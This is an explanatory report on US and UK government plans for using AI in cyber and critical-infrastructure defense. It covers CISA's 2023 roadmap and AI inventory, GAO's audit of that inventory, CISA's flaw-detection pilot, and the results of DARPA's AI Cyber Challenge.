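# Government roadmaps for AI in cyber and critical infrastructure defense

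## What the official documents are and how to read them

Since 2023, governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and allied countries have published many documents on how artificial intelligence should help defend computer networks and essential services. These include agencies' plans for their own work, presidential orders, lists of tools already in use, advice to industry, and auditors' reports. They differ widely in what they require and in how they use the terms "AI" and "cybersecurity".

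US law uses the term "critical infrastructure" for the systems a country cannot do without, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and telecommunications. The legal definition dates from 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, and covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Federal policy sorts them into 16 sectors, according to *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an overview the Congressional Research Service wrote for members of Congress.

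### Who defends what

Operators do most of the daily work of defense. A water company or a bank runs its own network, buys its own security tools and decides when to install updates. Private firms own much of US critical infrastructure, and their partnerships with the federal government are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service points out that a federal initiative therefore often depends on whether companies choose to take part, pay the up-front costs, and report break-ins quickly even when the news will hurt them. A plan to put AI in a power company's control room needs either the company's agreement or a regulator with the authority to require it.

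The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has two roles that are easy to confuse. Goldstein (2022), then a senior official at the agency, told a House committee that CISA is the operational lead for federal cybersecurity and the national coordinator for critical infrastructure. It can give instructions to civilian federal agencies in the first role, but mostly relies on persuasion in the second. The law requires its director to "coordinate a national effort", as CISA noted in its *Section 9002 NDAA Report* (2023), and in some sectors another department takes the lead.

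CISA has shrunk since it wrote its first plans for AI. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, have left or lost their jobs under the second Trump administration, and the White House's 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. The agency is trying to rebuild, and in September 2026 it had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. In March 2025 DHS also ended the legal framework under which companies and officials had discussed weaknesses in confidence, and President Trump called on states and local governments to take more of the responsibility. Plans from 2023 or 2024 that have CISA coordinating industry were therefore written for a bigger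 agency and for meetings that DHS has since stopped.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is best known for intercepting foreign communications, but it also has a defensive branch. The NSA says this branch protects national security systems, meaning military and classified networks, with an initial focus on the companies that build equipment for the armed forces. The branch also publishes advisories that any network owner can use. In September 2026 the agency was reorganizing into five "mission centers", including one for cybersecurity and one for AI. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that it was still unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the unit through which the NSA works with industry.

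In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the national technical authority on cyber security. It writes guidance for businesses, public bodies and individuals, and helps victims restore their operations after an attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body that tests leading AI models before and after release, including for how much they can help with a cyberattack, according to its *About* page. AISI states that these tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved AISI to the center of government, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Older British documents therefore place AISI under its former department.

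### Five defensive jobs

Defending a network or a service comes down to five jobs, and AI could help with any of them.

- Finding flaws: a hospital checks the code of its appointment website and discovers that a stranger could read other patients' records.
- Fixing them: the hospital's software supplier writes a correction, tests it, and gets it onto every server that runs the faulty code.
- Detecting intrusions: a bank notices that a clerk's account has logged in at 3 a.m. from another country and is copying customer files.
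- Responding to them: the bank locks the account, cuts the affected machines off from the network and works out what the intruder took.
- Keeping physical services running: a power company loses a control computer to an attack and reroutes electricity so that homes stay lit.

The people who find software flaws are often not the people who fix them. In an afternoon, a researcher can find a flaw in software that thousands of small utilities run, but each utility then has to install the repair before it is protected.

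Keeping services running differs from the other jobs because it involves operational technology, the computers and controllers that run turbines, pumps and valves. Restarting a suspect turbine controller, unlike restarting a suspect office laptop, may cause the outage that the attacker wanted. The Congressional Research Service also distinguishes protecting particular assets from resilience, which means keeping electricity or water flowing even when some of the equipment is under stress.

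US technical guidance uses a slightly different division. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These help a manager organize a whole security program, but they are less useful for distinguishing uses of AI, since "protect" covers staff training and access control as well as software updates. In a slide presentation on AI, NIST lists five opportunities for defenders: threat detection, threat analysis, automated incident response, proactive risk management, and security governance. The list includes detection and response but not fixing software, unless "proactive risk management" is read to include it.

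### Defending with AI, securing AI, and countering attackers' AI

This report is about using AI for defense, but official documents usually combine that with two related activities. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from NIST, labels the three activities "Secure", "Defend" and "Thwart". "Secure" means protecting an organization's own AI systems, "Defend" means using AI to do security work, and "Thwart" means building resilience against attackers who use AI.

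One hospital could do all three. Stopping outsiders from corrupting an AI system that reads its X-rays is "Secure". Using an AI tool to look for intruders on its network is "Defend". Training receptionists to doubt convincing AI-written emails that impersonate the chief surgeon is "Thwart".

NIST draws the three as overlapping circles, and they do overlap. An AI tool that watches a network is itself software that an intruder may try to fool, so whoever installs it has to secure it as well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, similarly notes in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that generative AI brings new risks that can give attackers more to aim at. Flaw-finding overlaps in another way, because a model that finds a flaw for a system's owner can find the same flaw for an attacker. AISI's measurements of how well a model attacks also bear on defense, but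 only indirectly.

The boundary matters most for physical services. NIST's draft puts power grids' use of AI to balance loads under "Secure", as the law firm Covington noted in *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Such a system helps run the grid, and a security officer would see it as another system to protect. It becomes defensive only when the operator uses it to prevent a failure or withstand an attack. Many published lists of AI in infrastructure do not make this distinction, so readers have to make it for each entry.

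Two US examples show how easy it is to confuse the activities. CISA's AI roadmap puts all three aims in one sentence. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the unit of that name as working mainly to protect AI systems from theft, damage and manipulation. Until recently the unit was called the AI Security Center, which might suggest that it builds AI defenses.

That name reflects a change of vocabulary across the US government. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies now write "SI" instead of "AI". AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but in a federal document from late 2026 the phrase may refer to something as ordinary as a spam filter. Dickey's *AI by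 any other name?* reports that legal definitions are unchanged for now. GAO, which answers to Congress, still wrote "AI" in November.

### Purpose-built, general and hybrid systems

"AI" in these documents can also refer to very different systems. For example, a water utility may want to know whether someone is tampering with its pumps.

The utility could install a purpose-built system, one designed or trained for a single task. Engineers train a detector on two years of the utility's own readings of flow, pressure, tank levels and motor current. The detector learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when, for example, a pump runs at full power but the pressure behind it stays flat. It costs little to run and can operate inside the plant with no outside connection. But it has no information beyond those readings, and even a small error rate can produce many false alarms.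 Suppose it checks 20 pumps once a minute and raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks. That makes 20 × 1,440 ÷ 1,000, or about 29 false alarms a day, and tired operators will start to ignore them.

The utility could instead use a frontier general model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The staff give it the same readings, along with the shift log and the maintenance schedule, and ask whether anything looks wrong. The model may match a strange run at 2 a.m. to a test that a technician wrote down the day before, information the detector didn't have. It could also check the pump controller's code for flaws. But it may answer the same question differently on different days, which is why GAO separates such "nondeterministic" AI from "deterministic" AI, whose outputs are predictable. Using it may also mean sending sensitive details of the plant to an outside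 company.

A hybrid system puts a general model inside a tool with a fixed task and adds conventional software that limits or checks the model. In the utility's case, the detector raises the alarm, and the general model reads the logs and drafts an explanation. Ordinary code then confirms that every reading the model cites exists in the plant's database, and blocks any command the model tries to send to a pump. An operator then decides what to do.

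The kind of AI system a government has in mind affects who can supply it and how to test it usefully. A specialist firm, or the utility itself, can build a detector that monitors a pump. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so a plan that relies on these models also needs terms of access. Official texts often use only the term "AI", so the reader has to infer the kind of system from the task, and sometimes the text gives too little detail even for that.

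### What each kind of document can do

A roadmap is a plan that an agency makes mainly for itself. It is good evidence of the agency's priorities, but it doesn't reliably predict what the agency will do, since the agency can usually drop an item without breaking any law.

Binding directives come from someone with authority over the recipient. A president can direct federal departments through an executive order or a national security memorandum, and CISA can issue binding operational directives to civilian federal agencies. Neither kind of order normally binds a private water company, although a president can tell a department to write rules or offer help that eventually reach it.

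A use-case inventory is an agency's published list of the ways it uses or plans to use AI. It is closer to actual practice than a roadmap, but the agency writes the entries itself, and the length of the list can be misleading. DHS had this problem with a different list, its database of critical assets, which grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included local petting zoos alongside nuclear plants and dams, according to the Congressional Research Service.

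Guidance documents are voluntary. They include the NIST framework behind the "Secure, Defend, Thwart" draft and the information sheets that the NSA, CISA and foreign partners publish jointly, such as one from December 2025 on bringing AI into operational technology. Organizations may later have to follow this guidance if a regulator or an insurer starts to require it.

Audits are useful mainly because they come from outside the agency. GAO can check whether an agency did what it promised, and it reports to Congress, but it cannot order a fix. In August 2026, several Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to examine how the staff cuts had affected CISA. GAO's November study of AI and cybersecurity is a technology assessment, a milder kind of report than an audit, and it offers policymakers 16 options as a "menu of alternatives".

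### Mentioned, ordered, funded or tested

A single document may mention one idea in passing, set a firm deadline for another and report the results of a completed trial, so its type alone does not show how far a particular use of AI has progressed. Four terms distinguish these stages.

- Mentioned: an official text names the use as possible or desirable. "Automated incident response" on the NIST slide is an example.
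- Ordered: someone with authority has told a named body to do it, usually by a date.
- Funded: a government has set aside money for that use.
- Tested: somebody has run a system on the defensive job and reported what happened. CISA's pilot of AI tools for finding flaws in government software belongs here.

Orders, funding and testing can each happen without the others. A president can order something that Congress never funds, and an agency can test a tool that nobody ordered. It also matters what the money is for. AISI's budget of £66 million a year pays for research on AI models and their risks, and very little of it goes to anything like buying a tool to protect a hospital's network.

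"Tested" is the easiest of the four to apply too generously. An inventory entry that describes a tool as in use shows that an agency runs it, but without published results nobody outside the agency can tell whether it catches intruders. A laboratory score for breaking into practice systems is evidence of a model's skill, but finding out whether the model helps a short-staffed utility takes a trial in a utility or a similar setting. A use still counts as tested if the tool did badly.

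## CISA's 2023–2024 roadmap and its inventory of AI uses

CISA published its first plan for AI on November 14, 2023, two weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI across the federal government. The roadmap combined the tasks that the order had given CISA with others that the agency chose for itself (CISA, 2023). In the announcement, *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (CISA, 2023), then-director Jen Easterly called AI "the most powerful technology of our lifetimes" and also a source of "enormous risks".

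### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) has two sets of tasks on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The first mostly concerns the dangers of AI. Agencies had to consider how AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to failures and attacks. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI's cybersecurity risks, and DHS had 180 days to work NIST's AI risk framework into its safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. White House officials were then to coordinate work to make some or all of those guidelines mandatory.

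The second set is about using AI for defense. The secretaries of defense and homeland security each had 180 days, until late April 2024, to complete a pilot project testing AI, "such as large-language models", for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in critical government software, systems and networks. The Defense Department's pilot would cover national security systems, and DHS's would cover the rest of the government. By July 26, 2024 (day 270), each also had to send the White House a report on any vulnerabilities that AI had helped to find and fix.

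CISA carried out the DHS pilot, which the order required. The order did not provide for a similar trial at a hospital or power company.

### One defensive use among 24 objectives

CISA divided the roadmap into five "lines of effort", with 24 objectives between them.

| Line of effort | Objectives | How CISA proposed to measure success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use AI in CISA's own work | 6 | More "responsible uses" of AI tools |
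| 2. Make AI systems secure | 6 | Closer adherence to CISA's guidance |
| 3. Protect infrastructure from malicious use of AI | 3 | Number of publications and engagements |
| 4. Work with other agencies, foreign partners and the public | 5 | Share of guidance written with partners |
| 5. Build AI expertise among staff | 4 | More AI expertise in the workforce |

Only the first line of effort in CISA's roadmap is about the agency's own use of AI. The second matches what NIST later called "Secure". The third mainly matches what NIST called "Thwart", but it overlaps with "Secure" because it includes JCDC.AI, a new group in which AI companies, officials and infrastructure operators would deal with threats to AI systems. The fourth and fifth cover policy meetings, joint publications, hiring and training.

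Even within the roadmap's first line of effort, only objective 1.6 covers using AI in cyber defense. Objectives 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 prepare for that use, so a generous count is four of the roadmap's 24 objectives.

Under Objective 1.1, CISA promised to set up oversight of its own AI, with ethical, legal and privacy checks. It would also review its existing uses of AI, write guidance for staff on generative AI, and create a structure for adopting AI in its cyber defense teams. Objective 1.2 covered the inventory, for which CISA would collect its uses of AI, review them and decide which mattered most. Under Objective 1.3, CISA would direct research toward gaps in its teams' capabilities, build a safe testbed for AI, and write technical requirements for cybersecurity tools.

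Objectives 1.4 and 1.5 were meant to limit the harm that CISA's own AI might do. The agency would prepare for incidents involving its AI, including by creating procedures for redress, and evaluate models continuously. It would also look for bias at every stage from development to maintenance and assess the quality of training data.

Objective 1.6 is the only one that names a specific defensive task. CISA said it would "explore" testing and deploying AI for cyber defense, including to detect vulnerabilities in critical government software, systems and networks, and would write down the lessons.

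The wording of Objective 1.6 closely follows the executive order but is weaker in two ways. The order required a completed pilot, while "explore" commits CISA to very little. The order also covered both finding and fixing flaws, while the objective mentions only detection.

This was probably loose drafting rather than a decision to drop repairs. In its published answers to common questions about the roadmap, CISA said it would test AI for "finding and addressing" vulnerabilities in civilian government systems. On the same page, it suggested two other defensive uses that did not become objectives. One is translating old code into "memory-safe" languages, which rule out a common class of programming error that attackers exploit, and the other is using software to read incoming threat reports and automate incident reporting.

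### Measuring use instead of protection

CISA listed two outcomes for the first line of effort. It would review its programs to see where AI might help, and its staff would use AI to deal with threats to critical networks "before damaging intrusions occur". The second outcome is about stopping attacks, but the proposed measure only tracks how widely CISA uses AI. The agency could do well on that measure by giving every office an AI tool, even if the rate of intrusions stayed the same.

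The roadmap calls these measures "notional" and says CISA's annual operating plans will contain more specific ones. It also acknowledges that effectiveness, as distinct from performance, is difficult to measure. Nobody can directly count the break-ins that a tool prevented. CISA could still have chosen measures closer to the goal, such as how many planted flaws a tool finds in test software, or how long analysts take to notice a staged break-in with and without AI.

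None of the measures for the other four lines of effort counts prevented attacks either. Publications, meetings and training may help, but an agency can increase all of them without making anyone safer.

### AI as a kind of software

The roadmap gives little detail about what sort of AI CISA expected to use, usually calling it "AI-enabled software tools". It takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, which includes both a simple detector of unusual network traffic and the most capable chatbot.

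CISA regarded all of these as software, so its main policy for AI was "secure by design", which it was already urging on the makers of ordinary software. Under this policy, the company that makes a product takes responsibility for its security from the start, so that customers do not have to fix an unsafe product after buying it. The roadmap says that AI may differ from other software but that "fundamental security practices still apply".

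This approach works well for a tool that CISA buys, checks and installs, but less well for a frontier general model, which an agency often reaches through the developer's servers. If the developer updates the model after the agency has finished its checks, its answers to the same security question may change. The continuous evaluation in Objective 1.4 would help with that, but the roadmap has no plan for getting access to the strongest models or comparing them with purpose-built tools. Its objectives mention generative AI once, in the promise of staff guidance, and do not mention large language models, although the executive order did.

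The roadmap therefore seems to be a plan for purpose-built and hybrid products, with AI as one feature among others. Expecting such products was reasonable in late 2023, when general models were still poor at finding flaws in real software.

### What CISA listed in December 2024

A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and the requirement later became law, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS compiles one inventory for the whole department. CISA explains its own entries on a separate page, which it updated on December 16, 2024, and lists the technique and stage of development for each.

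The page lists seven active uses, five of which involve cybersecurity. The other two are CISAChat, which searches and summarizes the agency's internal files, and a tool that drafts summaries of its publications. CISA also describes ideas, research projects and commercial products that fall outside the reporting rules. The table below includes the cyber defense uses from both groups, sorted by defensive task.

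| Use | Defensive job | Kind of system | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting vulnerability reports | Finding flaws | Machine learning and language processing | Idea |
| Penetration-testing software that suggests repairs | Finding and fixing flaws | Commercial hybrid with generative AI | In use |
| Spotting unusual traffic on federal networks | Detecting intrusions | Mostly purpose-built | In operation |
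| Spotting unusual traffic on infrastructure networks | Detecting intrusions | Mostly purpose-built | Initiation |
| Scoring shared threat reports | Detecting intrusions | Purpose-built | In operation |
| Removing personal details from threat reports | Detecting intrusions (privacy check) | Purpose-built | In operation |
| Combining threat information from many sources | Detecting intrusions | Generative AI | Idea |
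| Analyzing malicious code | Detecting and responding | Deep learning, with some generative AI | Initiation |
| Examining evidence after an attack | Responding | Statistical models | Idea |
| Processing incident reports | Responding | Generative AI and language processing | Research |

The first traffic monitor covers civilian federal agencies. Sensors record traffic to and from those agencies and produce terabytes of logs a day, far more than people can read. An algorithm looks for patterns in the logs without labeled examples of good and bad traffic. It also matches up related records, which analysts used to do by hand, and highlights anything unusual. Analysts view the results alongside alerts from fixed rules and choose what to investigate.

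The second monitor does a similar job for infrastructure companies that have joined CyberSentry, CISA's voluntary network-monitoring program. It matters more for essential services than the first, but in December 2024 its AI component was still at "initiation", the first stage of development. A tool listed as "active" in this inventory is not necessarily running. In its entries for both monitors, CISA lists generative AI among the techniques but does not explain what it does.

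Three of the five active cyber uses were in operation. Of these three, one removes personal details from reports, another scores the reports, and only the federal traffic monitor searches for intruders. As CISA describes them, none of the five acts against an intruder without human involvement.

No active use in the inventory was for finding software flaws, the one job that Objective 1.6 had named. According to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, the agency delivered its report on the required pilot on July 26, 2024, the deadline. Five months later, the closest entries in the inventory were an idea for sorting vulnerability reports that others submit and a commercial product for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to expose weak points. That product was also the only listed tool that helped with repairs.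 No entry was for keeping physical services running during an attack.

The number of entries is a poor guide to progress. CISA formed the entry for the federal traffic monitor partly by merging in two older entries for similar tools. The total went down, though CISA did not report giving up any capability. CISAChat and a system that monitors the whole civilian government each count as one use, so they add equally to success by the roadmap's own measure. The page gives no detection rates or false-alarm rates for any of the tools.

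### What GAO found in the DHS inventory

The two tools that handle threat reports belong to Automated Indicator Sharing, a service through which companies and agencies voluntarily send CISA technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. They were the only two cybersecurity entries in the first DHS inventory, published in 2022, and GAO set out to examine both in an audit it completed in February 2024.

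In July 2023, after several interviews and document requests, CISA staff told GAO auditors that the scoring tool was not AI and that nobody had developed or deployed it as AI. GAO concluded that one of the two entries was wrong and that the DHS inventory of AI for cybersecurity was "not accurate".

The disagreement was partly about the definition of AI. CISA now describes the scoring tool as a decision tree, a series of branching questions that leads to a score. For example, it checks whether CISA's analysts have already verified the technical details in a report. Engineers can write such a tree by hand or have software learn one from data. DHS headquarters told GAO that it had included the tool because it met the broad legal definition of AI then in force for inventories.

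The larger problem was that the DHS technology office took each agency's word that a tool was AI, without checking. The office reviewed 79 proposed entries from across the department and published 21. It removed sensitive uses and pure research. When it asked for corrections, some agencies did not reply. CISA's engineers told GAO that they did not understand how to get an entry taken off the list.

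GAO then assessed the remaining tool, which looks for names, addresses and other personal details in the threat reports. The tool flags possible matches, and an analyst confirms or rejects each one and removes details unrelated to the threat. GAO compared CISA's management of the tool with 11 good practices. CISA had fully carried out four and had made some progress on five. It had not carried out the other two, which were documenting where the data used to develop the tool came from and assessing whether that data was reliable.

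GAO did not report that the tool performed badly, and the failure to document data does not prove that it did. The audit does show that the 2022 inventory revealed little about AI in cyber defense. One of the inventory's two entries was arguably not AI, and the other protected privacy rather than looking for attackers.

DHS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and has since carried them out, according to GAO's follow-up. In September 2024, CISA began tracking how often the privacy tool's flags are wrong and how long a report then takes to reach other organizations. These are much better measures than the roadmap's count of uses. In October, DHS issued guidance that makes a named manager in each agency responsible for the accuracy of its entries. The scoring tool nevertheless appeared in CISA's list two months later, labeled "AI-driven" and with no mention of the staff's earlier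 view.

The department-wide inventory has grown quickly since then. DHS listed 158 active uses in December 2024, up from 67 a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Department of Homeland Security reveals nearly 160 ways it's using AI*. The January 2026 edition had 238 entries, but Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) found that 86 of them were for law enforcement. The border and immigration agencies accounted for more than half of the total, so the overall growth is not a good measure of AI use in cyber defense.

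Accuracy has remained a problem. Nextgov also reported that the department's inspector general had found 66 uses initially missing from the mandatory reporting. When DHS revised the list in July 2026, it deleted one tool without explanation and moved another from full use back to a pilot, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). A translation tool for immigration interviews had been running for a year before the inventory showed it as in use. These cases are outside cybersecurity, but they come from the same reporting system that GAO criticized.

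### What became of the roadmap

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. By then, CISA had finished the one-off tasks the order gave it. The last of these was the pilot, the roadmap's main defensive project. The revocation came too late to stop the pilot, but it removed the order that much of the roadmap was based on.

CISA's main AI page still listed the roadmap as its "whole-of-agency plan" in September 2025. The agency has since stamped "ARCHIVE" on every page of the document. A notice on CISA's *Roadmap for AI* page says that archived material is outdated and "may not reflect current policy or programs". CISA wrote the plan for 2023 and 2024, before staff cuts reduced the workforce in which it meant to build AI expertise.

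CISA remained interested in AI after the roadmap. In November 2025 its chief information officer, Robert Costello, said the agency wanted to experiment with automated updates on low-risk systems, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Looks to Expand AI Use to Speed Testing, Streamline Security*. He also said AI could identify the vulnerabilities that pose a real danger, so that staff don't have to rush to fix every flaw with a high severity score. Both ideas concern repairs, which Objective 1.6 left out.

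A June 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026) has taken over part of the roadmap's role. It requires CISA to issue binding directives and guidance to expand AI-enabled defensive tools and, where appropriate, to help agencies and infrastructure operators get access to frontier models. The 2023 roadmap did not mention frontier models.

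## Two government tests of automated flaw-finding

The US government twice tested AI's ability to find software flaws, first in a pilot required by Executive Order 14110 and then in a public contest that the Pentagon's research agency ran from 2023 to 2025. In the pilot, CISA found that AI products could add almost nothing to the tools its analysts already had. In the contest, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them without human help.

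### CISA's pilot

From late 2023 to early 2024, CISA examined whether vulnerability detection products that use AI, including large language models, are more effective than products that don't. It limited the trial to products available by December 31, 2023, and concentrated on newer types, such as those using language models. The AI had to fit a service that CISA already offered, and the task had to have "a clear and testable definition of accuracy".

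The team tried the products in a controlled environment, where testers can know in advance which flaws exist. It also tried them during CISA's security assessments of other agencies' networks, in which analysts look for weak points in live systems.

CISA found that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools, not as a replacement for them. Analysts sometimes needed substantial time to learn the new tools, and the resulting improvement "may be negligible". The tools also sometimes behaved unpredictably, in ways that were hard to troubleshoot.

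Burgan, who covered the results for MeriTalk, left out CISA's qualifier "in some cases," which made a mixed result sound uniformly poor. But CISA did not say how many cases it meant, so "negligible" might describe one bad product or most of them. Its fact sheet has no product names, no count of products or networks, and no accuracy scores, even though the team had chosen a task on which it could measure accuracy.

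The pilot had other limits. Nobody knows how many flaws a working network contains, so testers can count the flaws a product finds but not those it misses. A commercial product combines a model with alerts, menus and other software, so a disappointing result does not show which part was at fault. CISA's published findings cover only detection, although the order had also asked about fixing flaws. The pilot took place on federal networks, so it provides little evidence of how the products would perform in a water utility's control room.

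### DARPA's contest

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky research for the US military. For its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA asked teams to build a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds and repairs software flaws on its own. DARPA had run a similar contest from 2014 to 2016, but with simplified programs on a specially made operating system. The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software, the freely shared code inside many commercial products. DARPA's counterpart for health research, ARPA-H, joined in March 2024 because hospitals also depend on such software.

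Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by finalists and organizers, the systems in the final ran for about 143 hours, and nobody could step in if something broke. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models.

The organizers copied 24 open-source projects, including Wireshark, which engineers use to inspect network traffic, and several programs that handle medical data. They then planted flaws in the copies. Most of the flaws were new, though modeled on old ones, so that a language model could not just reproduce the answer from its training data. About half the flaws could be anywhere in a project's code. The rest were in a batch of recent changes, which the systems received separately, as if a developer were having new code checked before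 release.

A correct patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw earned up to two, since a repair saves a developer more work. Late answers earned less, and a high share of wrong answers reduced a team's score. The organizers also checked patches by hand after the final, according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

### How a hybrid system finds and fixes a flaw

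All seven finalists built systems that combined language models with older methods of program analysis. The most important of these methods is fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it fail. *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), by the New York security company Trail of Bits, explains roughly how the second-placed system, Buttercup, works.

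1. It downloads a project's source code and builds the program, both with and without "sanitizers". A sanitizer is extra code that stops the program when it does something unsafe, such as reading past the end of a block of memory.
2. Conventional tools make a searchable map of the code, showing for instance which functions call which others. The language models use this map to look up the parts they need.
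3. A fuzzer starts running the program, and a language model writes test inputs for it to use and alter.
4. When an input sets off a sanitizer, crashes the program or makes it hang, Buttercup saves that input as a "proof of vulnerability".
5. Conventional software groups the proofs that seem to come from the same flaw, so that the system does not repair it twice.
6. Several AI agents work on a patch. They divide up the jobs of finding the cause, planning a fix, writing the code and learning from failed attempts.
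7. Buttercup rebuilds the program with the patch and runs the proofs again. It also runs tests of the program's normal functions. If the program still fails, the agents try again.

The language model helps most where random changes would fail. One planted flaw could be reached only through a valid PDF file containing a certain kind of form. A fuzzer that alters bytes at random will usually damage such a file so that the program never reaches the form. A language model can read the source code, work out what input the program requires, and write a short script that produces a suitable file. Even if that file doesn't trigger the flaw, the fuzzer may only need to change it slightly.

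Conventional software, in turn, checks the model's work. A model may convincingly describe a flaw that doesn't exist, so the software tests whether the proof makes the program fail. This check matters to the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after AI-written reports overwhelmed them with unconfirmed findings.

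The teams disagreed about how much to leave to the models. According to OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, Trail of Bits believes that AI works best on small, focused problems. The company used cheaper models inside a fixed sequence of steps. Theori, which came third, gave its AI agents much more freedom. Team Atlanta, the winner, ran many methods side by side, including eight different patching agents. In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, recalled that competitors had begun "pretty skeptical" and had expected traditional program analysis to win.

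### The results

DARPA published the main results in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The table compares them with the semifinal a year earlier, using figures from DARPA (2024) and from program manager Carney's award-ceremony slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. All numbers are totals or averages across the competing teams.

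| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so older documents give lower percentages. The corrected announcement still says that the teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 68% is the share of all planted flaws that they patched. They patched 80% of the flaws they identified.

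No single system did this well; Trail of Bits (2025) reported finding 28 flaws and patching 19. DARPA's rule changes between rounds also contributed to the jump from the semifinal. In the semifinal, a team could get credit for a patch only if its own system had proved the flaw existed. DARPA dropped this requirement for the final, which helped systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

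Nobody had planted the 18 real flaws. The teams supplied 11 patches for them, all in Java programs, and none for the six flaws in C programs. Later counts were higher, and Zhang and colleagues give 25 real flaws, of which the systems patched 12. According to Woeste in *Hack to the Future*, a security firm reproduced 27 issues before anyone reported them to the projects, but several were not security problems. The developers of Apache POI, for example, already warn users to expect errors of any kind when it processes documents, so they don't treat such an error as a vulnerability.

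To see how much of the success came from AI, Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the same 63 flaws after the contest. Under ideal laboratory conditions, fuzzing could find 34 of them. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Together, the contest systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, which the researchers attribute largely to the language models. Fifteen of those 22 were in recent code changes, where a model could read what had changed and work out how to make the code fail.

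The rankings are less informative about AI. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, mainly because its system kept running throughout the final. One task based on Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled the systems in second and third place. The main scheduling computer for Lacrosse, which came last, ran out of memory and failed. These are ordinary engineering failures, but they would also affect a defender who relied on such a system.

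DARPA's best-known figure from the final is a cost of about $152 per task, which it compared with the hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. The comparison understates the cost per flaw because one flaw could account for several tasks. Carney's slides define a task as any successful proof, patch, assessment of a bug report, or bundle of related answers. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that they patched, but this overstates the cost of a single repair because the seven teams often repaired the same flaws. Trail of Bits spent $39,600, or about $2,100 for each of its 19 patches. None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems, for which each finalist had received $2 million.

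The quality of the patches was weaker. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong, according to Zhang and colleagues. They also tested an August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent. Experts found that about 38% of its patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some faulty patches hid a crash without removing its cause. Others broke something the tests didn't cover. For example, one stopped an image program from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colors along their edges. An operator who installed such a system's patches without review would sometimes replace a security flaw with a malfunction.

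### Why the two tests came out so differently

CISA measured what AI added to existing tools, while DARPA counted every flaw that a whole system found, including those a fuzzer could have found without AI. By CISA's standard, the contest's gain from AI was closer to 22 flaws than to 54, which is still far from negligible.

The systems also differed. CISA's analysts had to learn commercial products and fit them into their usual work. The contest teams had two years to build a system for one narrow job, and the rules did not allow users, so no one had to learn to use it. A hybrid that its designers have tuned for known tasks should do better than a product that new users are trying out.

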